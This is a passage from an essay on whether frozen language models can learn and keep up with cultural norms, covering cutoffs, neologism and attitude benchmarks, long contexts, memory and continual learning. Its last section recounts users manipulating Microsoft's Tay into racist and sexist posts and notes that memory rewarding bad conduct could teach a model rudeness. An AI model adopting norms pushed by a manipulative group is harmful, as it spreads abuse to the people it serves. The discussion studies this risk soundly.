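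Language models work this way on a practical scale, with the conversation so far in the prompt. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* says the model accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, which is roughly 690,000 English words, or 77 hours of talk at 150 words a minute. A frozen model could therefore remember the sick brother from Monday to Thursday if every exchange stayed in one conversation. The history disappears when a new conversation begins, unless developers store it in an external memory.

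Changes in the wider world are harder for Block's machine to handle. Block considers the objection that a machine with an old table couldn't say what it thought of the latest events in the Middle East. He replies that one can be intelligent without knowing current events. The programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the past twenty-five years, or they could do the much harder job of reprogramming it periodically.

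This is a good answer about intelligence, but Edmonds and Gershenson were asking whether a machine could pass as an ordinary person. Unless the judge expected castaways, Crusoe would stand out as soon as the conversation turned to the news. Cultural competence is a less demanding standard than passing as an ordinary person. Crusoe's hosts could accept many of his manners and excuse his ignorance of politics, along with any manners that had become outdated after twenty-five years.

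### Missing information and missing competence

One way to tell whether someone lacks information or competence is to give them the information and see how they use it. A scientist who came back in spring 2020 from six months at a remote Antarctic station might have offered to shake hands. After one explanation of the pandemic she would have stopped, and she could have worked out for herself that hugging and sharing a glass were also unwelcome, because she had lacked only the information and not the competence to apply it.

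Hearing that "people don't joke about that any more" would help the woman in Seoul less. She would still have to judge which similar jokes have become offensive, who minds, and whether an old friend may tell them in private. People who stayed learned this from hundreds of small reactions. Each reaction is only a piece of information, but someone who has missed enough of them will have worse judgement than her friends, and no single explanation will correct that.

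A competent person who has been away also knows what has probably changed. She would expect a bus ticket's price to have changed before she would expect people to have stopped bowing. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for something similar in six models. The researchers trained a simple detector, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since the model's training ended. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the probe ranked them correctly between 80% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. The models carry some information about which of their facts are out of date, but they may not use it when they answer. The test also used facts that change on a definite date, such as who holds an office, and manners rarely change that way.

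### How models fare on newer text

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about language models trained on old Polish texts, summarises two studies of the effect of ageing on models, both from before chatbots became popular. In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues found that models did worse on text written after their training period, and that making them larger did not by itself solve the problem. In 2022, Luu and colleagues measured the same effect on eight tasks and found that further pretraining recovered only part of the loss.

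Thomas, Adam Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate small model on each year's text from three large web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They then tested each model on every year. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they calculated:

excess loss = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

Here *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss, a measure of how badly a model trained on text from year *s* predicts text from year *t*. For example, the excess loss of a 2015 model on 2020 text is its loss minus that of a model trained on 2020 text. The excess was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with the gap. It was also larger when a model predicted text from after its training year than from before it. Cultural change doesn't explain all of the excess. In 2017, the archive behind all three collections began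 to cover many more websites, and AI-written text seems to have increased after 2022.

Other tests show no decline. *Test of Time* (2025) used questions that a language model had written from research papers published over 26 months, and eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. On a coding test where researchers had reported a decline, the decline disappeared when a model rephrased the problems. A general skill such as programming apparently doesn't decay just because time passes. The decline should be clearest where the answer itself is new, as with slang.

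### New words and new meanings

*Gapbunssa* is a Korean word for a sudden awkward silence, made by taking one syllable from each of three other words. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 such neologisms, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models on words from before and after their training cutoffs. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the 13 commercial models.

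| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The models did much worse on new words when they had to rely on memory, but they remained good at using context. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) uses this ability by giving models examples of a word in use and having them define its new meaning. An emigrant who first hears *gapbunssa* just after an awkward silence would similarly have to infer its meaning from context.

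The models were also weak on words from just before their cutoffs. Of the words that Kim and colleagues had found online, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data ends in February 2026, defined 69% of those from 2020, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a model trained soon afterwards has seen only a fraction of what they will write, and its knowledge gets sparser well before its official cutoff. The scores count only fully correct answers, and many Koreans would also struggle to define some of the words, so the decline is more informative than the scores themselves.

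A new meaning of a familiar word may cause more trouble than a new word, because the word doesn't look unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues describe an error involving the Korean version of "taco trade", in which models can mistake the acronym "taco" for the older word with the same spelling. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) compares models trained on separate historical periods. The researchers would expect a model of an early period to have trouble with "car" meaning an automobile, and later models to accept it. They traced two senses of "station" that became more acceptable along different paths.

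### Shifting attitudes

Between 1996 and 2018, the share of Bangladeshis who told a survey that army rule was a very bad way to govern the country fell from 70.1% to 38.9%. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,360 pairs of results like this one, each showing how people in one country answered the same question in two years between 1985 and 2022. Six models had to predict the full spread of answers for both years. When attitudes had shifted more than slightly, a model's two predictions were usually both closer to the same year's results. Each prediction was closer to its own year's results in only 9% to 15% of these pairs. When the question named no year, the models' predictions best matched the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases.

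In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models about values such as religious faith, obedience and national pride in 40 countries. When the question didn't mention a year, the models placed countries fairly close to their latest survey results. But for the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, the models' answers best matched a survey from, on average, 4.5 to 7.0 years before the latest one. Naming the latest survey's year in the question made almost no difference.

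The method exaggerates this lag. A model's answer can match the latest survey or an older one but never a newer one, so every random error counts as being behind. The lag doesn't come from having stopped learning, because the surveys ended by 2023 and one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, learned from text up to January 2026. Models learn from decades of writing at once, which probably makes their picture of a country outdated from the day of release.

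The effect is much larger when a model's training text ends in a different era. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares a model restricted to historical text with another model on twelve contested moral questions, worded to make sense before 1930. The models gave opposing answers to ten. The questions were deliberately chosen to be contested, so the result doesn't mean that people have reversed most of their moral views in a century.

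### How old a model's knowledge gets

Developers publish the date when a model's training data ends. The table combines these dates with release dates from the developers and from Kim and colleagues. The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

| Model | Training data ends | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | December 2025 |
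| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 |

The 2026 models were thus released with knowledge that was already four or five months old, and they will stay in use for much longer than that. Anthropic promises on its specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, not to retire the model before June 9, 2027, and Amazon will keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 8, 2027. By those dates each model will be at least 16 months out of date. Users can switch to a newer model sooner, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 within six months of Fable 5.

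A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all ends in January 2026.

### Searching for what has changed

Most leading models can search the web, which is a good remedy when somebody asks what a new word means. Kim and colleagues tested three models, with and without search, on about fifty words that appeared after each model's cutoff. Search raised the share of correct definitions from 23% to 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 15% to 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If partly correct answers count, the three reached 93%, 85% and 69% with search.

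Looking things up is less useful when nobody has asked about them. A model writing a birthday message for a teenager has no obvious reason to check whether a phrase it has always used has become embarrassing. Even if it did, a definition might not mention that the phrase sounds ridiculous from anyone over thirty. People who stay in a culture learn this by hearing who uses the phrase and seeing who winces. Some of this reaches the web in complaints and jokes, but a model would have to read many of them to learn how the phrase comes across, and it would have to start again in the next conversation.

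### Replacing one fixed model with another

Regular retraining should give a model more of this feel, since it adds a lot of recent writing. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of how models judge what the law would consider reasonable, recommends retraining for some uses. It warns of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities rather than present ones, and asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic. It also suggests labelling models with their cutoff dates and avoiding them where attitudes are changing fast.

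Retraining replaces one compiled system with another. Block imagines a similar arrangement for tests of unlimited length, in which programmers keep adding to the table during the conversation without hearing what the judge says. They could add the latest news, but not facts about the judge's brother. Likewise, a newly trained model may handle this year's slang but have no information about a particular user.

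The replacement may also behave differently. In May 2026, Anthropic announced on its help page that it would soon remove Claude Sonnet 4.5, and pointed users to advice on "adapting to new model personas". To users, the service resembles an embassy that changes its staff every few months. Each new diplomat has a fairly recent briefing on the country, but may have a different sense of humour and has never met the people the last one knew.

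Edmonds and Gershenson wrote that systems must adapt as fast as problems change. Retraining a few times a year may be enough to keep up with a country's manners, but it is far too slow for a friendship or a choir. Their premise is therefore more convincing about shared history than about the wider culture. However, Block's machine and long prompts show that a system can use a shared history without its program changing.

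### How fast a culture moves

Much of a culture changes slowly enough that a model 16 months out of date will miss little. The Iranian custom of declining the first offer of tea, for example, is much older than any language model. In 79% of the pairs in *ChronoCulture*, attitudes had changed only slightly or moderately, and many of the pairs span a decade or more.

But averages hide sudden changes. Handshakes went from polite to alarming within weeks in 2020, and a model with a 2019 training cutoff would have confidently recommended them. Saha and colleagues also point out that their surveys cover reported attitudes and values, not everyday customs. Slang can change within a year while opinions about religion barely shift, so a frozen model will probably sound dated long before it is badly wrong about what people value.

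### Why a fixed model is easier to test

One clear benefit of stopping is that people use the same model the developer tested. If the developer checks thousands of replies before release and finds none that insult a guest, users have some assurance about later replies too. A model that kept learning from its users could pick up an insult the following week, so the developer would have to repeat the checks after every change.

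A model's test scores give less assurance about its later performance as the world changes. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 models on 12 sets of dated material and found that scores on older material were worse predictors of performance on new material. Using only the most recent year's score cut the prediction error by about a third, compared with averaging the scores from all the earlier years. On a coding test, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the researchers used problems from twelve months before instead of one month before.

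The same presumably applies to manners. If a model avoids every term on a list of insults, its developer can expect it to still avoid them next year, but by then people may have added new terms to the list. Someone has to keep writing new tests, ideally someone who still lives in the culture. Because the model is fixed, they at least know that a worse score comes from the new material.

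## Whether a system can learn a culture after release

Suppose a family in Isfahan talks to a language model every evening. On the first evening the model accepts an invitation it should have declined, and the grandmother tells it so. For her correction to affect what the model does two months later, the correction has to be stored. The service can keep the whole conversation in the prompt and rely on in-context learning, or it can save notes in an external memory. Or the developer can keep training the model on such corrections, which is called continual learning.

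### Keeping the whole conversation

The simplest method is to add every exchange to the prompt and have the model process the whole prompt before each reply. This keeps the grandmother's exact words, so nobody has to decide in advance which remarks will matter.

The context window limits how long a system can learn this way. Two hours of talk a day at 150 words a minute comes to 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens in English. At that rate, a window of a million tokens fills in about six weeks. A year of talk would need almost nine windows, and the twenty years of a Shirazi upbringing would need about 175.

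A million tokens is roughly the current maximum for the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for Anthropic's newest model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts only 922,000 as input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The family would reach that input limit in 38 days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 1,048,576 tokens for its input, reasoning and answer together, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. The family might run out of space sooner, because Persian usually takes more tokens per word than English. A million tokens also hold less text on newer Claude models than on older ones, according to Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026).

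Rereading everything also costs money. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and doubles the price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, so the input for a single reply with a full context window costs almost $15. If OpenAI still has the earlier text in its cache, the same input costs about 74 cents.

### How well models use a long conversation

A model may not make good use of six weeks of conversation, even if it all fits in the prompt. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the prompt grows, an effect known as "context rot".

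*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 26 models. It tested each model on texts of 8,000 tokens and longer, then averaged the results, giving longer texts more weight. When the maximum length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, scores fell by an average of 24.3%, with falls ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Part of the average fall comes from models with smaller context windows, because the study cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's window.

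Some abilities declined much faster than others. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 on in-context learning over the full range, but its score for retrieving a particular passage fell from 88 to 47. A model like this might pick up the family's general way of talking but fail to find what the grandmother said about one cousin.

Even the in-context learning score may overstate models' ability. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of this kind mostly involve sorting items into categories and learning the format of the answer. Its own tests include a harder skill, called pattern learning, which requires a model to work out someone's habits from many observations. In one task, the model reads a long series of games by a strong chess player and predicts that player's next move in a position the player has never faced. In another, it sees how somebody has ranked scientific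 papers and has to rank new ones by the same unstated preferences. A newcomer to a culture does something similar when working out whether a host's offer is sincere.

Yen and colleagues found that pattern learning sometimes improved at moderate prompt lengths but declined at long ones, even though longer prompts gave the models more examples to learn from. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at recalling facts, but many barely beat simple guessing strategies at pattern learning, especially in forecasting. Models that reason at length before answering often did worse than the base models they came from, partly because they reached their output limit before answering. Tasks such as chess and market forecasting differ from learning manners, and newer models may do better. But the result suggests that a model can use the grandmother's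 explicit correction more easily than a month of her hesitations and changes of subject.

### Summaries and notes

Many developers condense a conversation before the context window is full. Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. The programmer Spletzer (2026) reports in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now offers to do this at 400,000 tokens, even for models with a million-token window. The family would reach 400,000 tokens in about 17 days. Spletzer prefers to stay under 200,000 tokens and avoid compaction.

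An external memory keeps notes from one conversation to the next. After an exchange, the model writes down what seems worth keeping. When a new conversation begins, a program finds the stored notes most similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. *DYNA* (2026), which proposes storing new information as a network of linked facts, points out that external memory protects what the model already knew, because the model's weights never change.

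Notes don't fully replace the conversation they came from. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. Both could keep files and progress notes outside the window. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

A summary of a culture may lose more than a summary of a programming task, because tacit knowledge is the hardest to put into words. The note "Decline the first offer" leaves out the grandmother's tone when she made the offer. But the note doesn't have to contain everything, because the model also draws on what it learned in pretraining, just as the model in Finland needed no definition of "casually".

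### Learning norms from repeated meetings

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether notes can help a model learn unstated norms from the way others react. They created 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a "learner" model has a goal and talks to a character played by a larger model, Gemma4-31B. The character has a list of local norms that the learner can't see, and grants the learner's request only if the learner follows all of them.

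In one scenario, the learner wants a freight and cold-storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. Stacey banters, but she expects a practical proposal with clear figures and refuses anyone who tries to renegotiate after agreeing. Her instructions forbid her to explain these expectations or hint at them. If the learner breaks one, she can only turn cool, change the subject or say no.

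A judge model scores the conversation after each speaker has taken at most four turns. The score is 1 if the learner met every norm on the list, 0 if it missed some, and −1 if it committed any faux pas. A learner that met every norm in half the scenarios and committed a faux pas in a sixth of them would average about 0.33.

The learners were six small models, each with between 2 and 8 billion freely available weights. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of each. Two had no memory, and one of these reasoned about the situation before each reply. The third revised its notes on the character's beliefs and wishes at every turn, a method adapted from Dai and colleagues. The fourth reviewed the transcript and its score after each session and wrote down general norms for next time. Each learner attempted 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table gives average scores, which for the versions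 with memory come from the second and third attempts.

| Learner | No memory | Reasoning only | Notes revised every turn | Notes revised after each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
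| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

All six models did best with notes revised after each session. Both Llama models did worse with notes revised every turn than with no memory. Liu and colleagues suspect that updating so often makes a model overreact to details of a single exchange. People make this mistake too, such as when a visitor gets one cold reply and decides that nobody in the country likes small talk.

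Gemma4-E4B, the best learner, improved most in Japan, where it had started lowest. Its score rose from −0.05 to 0.23 there and from 0.33 to 0.51 in New Zealand. When the conversations were in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, its average score rose from 0.12 to 0.33. In a longer run of five meetings per scenario, its average rose from 0.21 at the first meeting to 0.35 at the fifth.

These gains partly reflect rehearsal, because whenever a learner met Stacey again, the program retrieved its notes from their previous meeting. Scenarios new to the learner better test whether it had learned something about New Zealand rather than about Stacey. In those, the notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. Some of the learning carried over to new scenarios, but less than the main results suggest.

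A model could also be remembering norms from its training text rather than learning them from the character. Liu and colleagues checked this with 15 scenarios in which they had changed or reversed real norms, for instance by having people owe special respect to children instead of elders. Descriptions of real cultures could not have taught the model these norms. Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with notes. But its upward trend over successive meetings was not statistically significant, and a score near zero is still far below competence.

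The notes were often reasonable, and they resembled the real norms well above chance. In the Gemma and Qwen families, smaller models' notes resembled the norms about as closely as larger models' notes did, but the larger models usually behaved better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the smaller models had more trouble using norms than inferring them. Models that could identify a taboo but still helped a user break it had a similar problem.

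These conversations were all between machines. The model that played Stacey also judged them, though without access to her private reasoning. Two people checked 60 of its judgments and accepted 55. In about one in twelve of the successful conversations that the researchers examined, the character revealed a norm. The learner also received its score, which real hosts don't give their guests. Real hosts also rarely agree so completely on what they expect. Neither memory could delete or condense old notes, which a system would need to do if it stayed with a family for years while the customs changed.

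The real norms came from written guides to each country. The experiment had no learner that simply read the guide before meeting Stacey, so it cannot show whether taking part taught the models anything that reading would not have. Adding such a learner would be easy and would come closer to testing Edmonds and Gershenson's premise. The results do show that, at least in simulation, a system with fixed weights can learn in situ, using in-context learning to improve its conduct through other people's reactions. It can begin to do so within a few short meetings.

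### Nicknames and private shorthand

Members of a group follow existing norms and also keep making small new ones. Two people who often refer to the same odd-looking chair may start by calling it "the one with the curved back and the missing arm" and end up calling it "the banana". Psychologists study this with reference games, in which a speaker repeatedly describes pictures so that a listener can pick out the right one. The descriptions get shorter with each round as the players settle on shared names.

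In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi had several models that can process images play such games. The models could generally follow a partner whose descriptions were getting shorter, but they didn't shorten their own. Some, such as GPT-4, did so only after very explicit instructions. A person who kept using the same long description for a week would seem not to have been listening.

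A year later, in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Evan Wang and Artzi trained models further on examples of people forming such conventions, and the models became significantly better at it in two new tests. After this training, the models could form conventions with a new partner inside the prompt, with no further change to their weights. A model's ability to learn after release may therefore depend on what developers teach it beforehand.

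Groups of models can also settle on conventions without human help. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put models into groups of between 24 and 200. Two members at a time each chose a name from a list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each had a record of only its own recent rounds, and none was told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still came to agree on one name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual models showed no initial preference between them. Once a group had agreed, a large enough minority that always used a different name could get the rest to switch to it. How large the minority had to be varied greatly between models.

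The models formed these conventions among themselves, and the conventions may differ from those of any human culture. A group of models could agree on how often to refuse tea and still be wrong by the standards of families in Isfahan. But the experiments are evidence that a system with frozen weights can help create customs, since remembering a few rounds was enough for the models to form the simplest kind.

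### Changing the weights

If the grandmother's correction changed the model's weights, the model would not need to reread it. But training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it soon lost the ability to add one.

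The network forgets the ones because it stores many things in the same weights. Training on the twos adjusts whichever weights reduce the errors on the twos, regardless of what those weights were doing for the ones. A child who learns the two times table keeps meeting ones in everyday life, whereas the network is trained only on what the researchers give it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) divides the usual remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes old examples with the new ones. Architectural methods give new material some capacity of its own. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A well-known example of regularisation, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

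loss on new material + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the value of a weight before the new training and *w*ᵢ is its value now. *F*ᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depended on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. Changing a weight with an *F* of 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as changing one with an *F* of 1 by the same amount, so training mostly changes the weights that mattered less to earlier tasks. If λ is too large, the model will hardly learn anything new.

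Some recent methods restrict the changes much more tightly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large set of memory slots, only a few of which were active for any piece of text. For each new fact, they trained only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a series of new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

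Forgetting may also be concentrated in a small part of a model. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of several models during further training to see which parts caused the forgetting. Much of the damage was in the numbers a model uses to produce tokens that rarely appear in the new text. For example, a model trained for a long time on a family's conversations about food and cousins might get worse at producing legal terms the family never uses. A one-line change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, without harming what the model learned from the new text. Restoring the affected numbers afterwards recovered less than 5%, so the forgetting has to be prevented during training.

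In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model invented facts one at a time. How well it kept the earlier facts depended on the data they used for the later ones, whichever training method they used. Even when the model could no longer state a fact, its probabilities still showed traces of it. Similarly, Nima, who had stopped doing taarof in France, might relearn it faster than a foreigner could learn it.

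*RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. When both methods had taught a new task equally well, the model trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning favouring solutions close to what the model already does. A system that talks to people and learns from their reactions would also be training on its own attempts, so the result favours this way of learning. However, none of these studies taught a model manners, and a family's reactions are a much less reliable reward than a mark for a correct answer.

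Even if forgetting were solved, someone would have to decide whose conversations may change which weights. If all users share one set, the grandmother's correction also changes how the model behaves for families who do the opposite. If each family has its own set, the model can adapt to the household, but the developer has to store and check thousands of versions. Storing each version as a set of added weights, as LoRA allows, takes less space but doesn't make the versions easier to check. Customers can't try either approach with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI does not offer further training for it. Further training therefore seems better suited to keeping up with the wider culture, and an external memory to preserving a history with particular people.

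### Is continual learning indispensable?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to making models as useful as human employees. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He thinks people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their failures. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play well just by reading the instructions, however good they became.

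The analogy suits a system that depends on notes. But unlike those students, a language model has read about many thousands of players, and a short instruction can draw on all of that reading. Patel accepts that models learn a good deal during a long session, though he objects that most of this understanding disappears when the session ends. He doubts that a written summary can preserve it in most kinds of work.

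In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect that learning from human writing will reach its limits and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such a system would have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years instead of a series of short conversations. For example, a language-teaching program could follow a student's progress over a long period and adapt its methods. Edmonds similarly proposed letting a machine's successes and failures with people guide its development. He wanted the machine to fit in, whereas Silver and Sutton favor this approach mainly because they think it could let machines discover things people don't know.

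Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that broad training and what a model can learn within a long context might be enough for most purposes, and called longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a scientific one. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning. The company's advice that developers use compaction for long conversations fits his position.

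DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may see the matter differently. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes an apparent record of a meeting with investors in May 2026. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls continual learning a major unsolved problem and a step towards AGI. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record, and the English version carries a warning that a program transcribed the meeting and that the speakers are not identified.

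Amodei and Patel are partly talking about different things. A system could learn its employer's habits from long prompts and notes well enough to be useful, as Amodei expects, and still fall short of a colleague with ten years' experience. On culture, the evidence so far favours Amodei for corrections that somebody can put into words. A memory can store a rule such as "don't accept the first time" indefinitely, and even small models improved by writing down such rules for themselves. Patel has the better case on habits that nobody states, because the models that Yen and colleagues tested often learned little from hundreds of thousands of tokens of experience in their context.

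It also would not follow that only changing the weights can help, because better training before release may correct weak pattern learning in long prompts, as it did with private shorthand. Researchers could test this by having three copies of the same model spend six weeks with a community, as Collins and Thorne suggest doing with experts. One copy would keep everything in its prompt, another would keep notes, and the third would train on the conversations every night. Members of the community could then judge all three in situations that had not come up before.

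### Learning the wrong norms

A system that learns manners from the people around it can learn bad ones. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to talk like a young American and learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Many of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever someone told it to, so they weren't evidence of learning, but Tay also produced offensive remarks of its own. Microsoft apologised and said that a coordinated group had exploited a weakness it had overlooked despite testing the system with many kinds of users.

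Tay arguably adapted quite well to the community it met. Its developers wanted it to learn from young Americans in general, but it heard disproportionately from people who enjoyed corrupting it. Parents usually limit a child's contact with such people in the early years, which Collins sees as one of the benefits of a family. Tay had neither this protection nor settled habits that could help it resist.

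Current models receive far more training before release, which should make them harder to corrupt, but an external memory could still lead them to behave badly. The memory that worked best for Liu and colleagues records whatever conduct earns a better reputation, so it has no safeguard against a group that rewards bad behavior. One of their invented norms required customers to be rude, and a learner could raise its score by complying.

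Groups of models may be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure as Tay was. In Ashery and colleagues' naming games, a determined minority could overturn a convention that everyone else had accepted. But no name in those games was better than another, so the experiment doesn't show that a minority could make models drop a norm they had good reason to keep.

Developers could train models to keep their original norms, but Arif and colleagues warned that such models might also dismiss real but unfamiliar customs. Developers could also let a community correct the system, as it corrects human newcomers. They would then have to decide whose corrections count, because the users who corrupted Tay were also teaching it how to behave.
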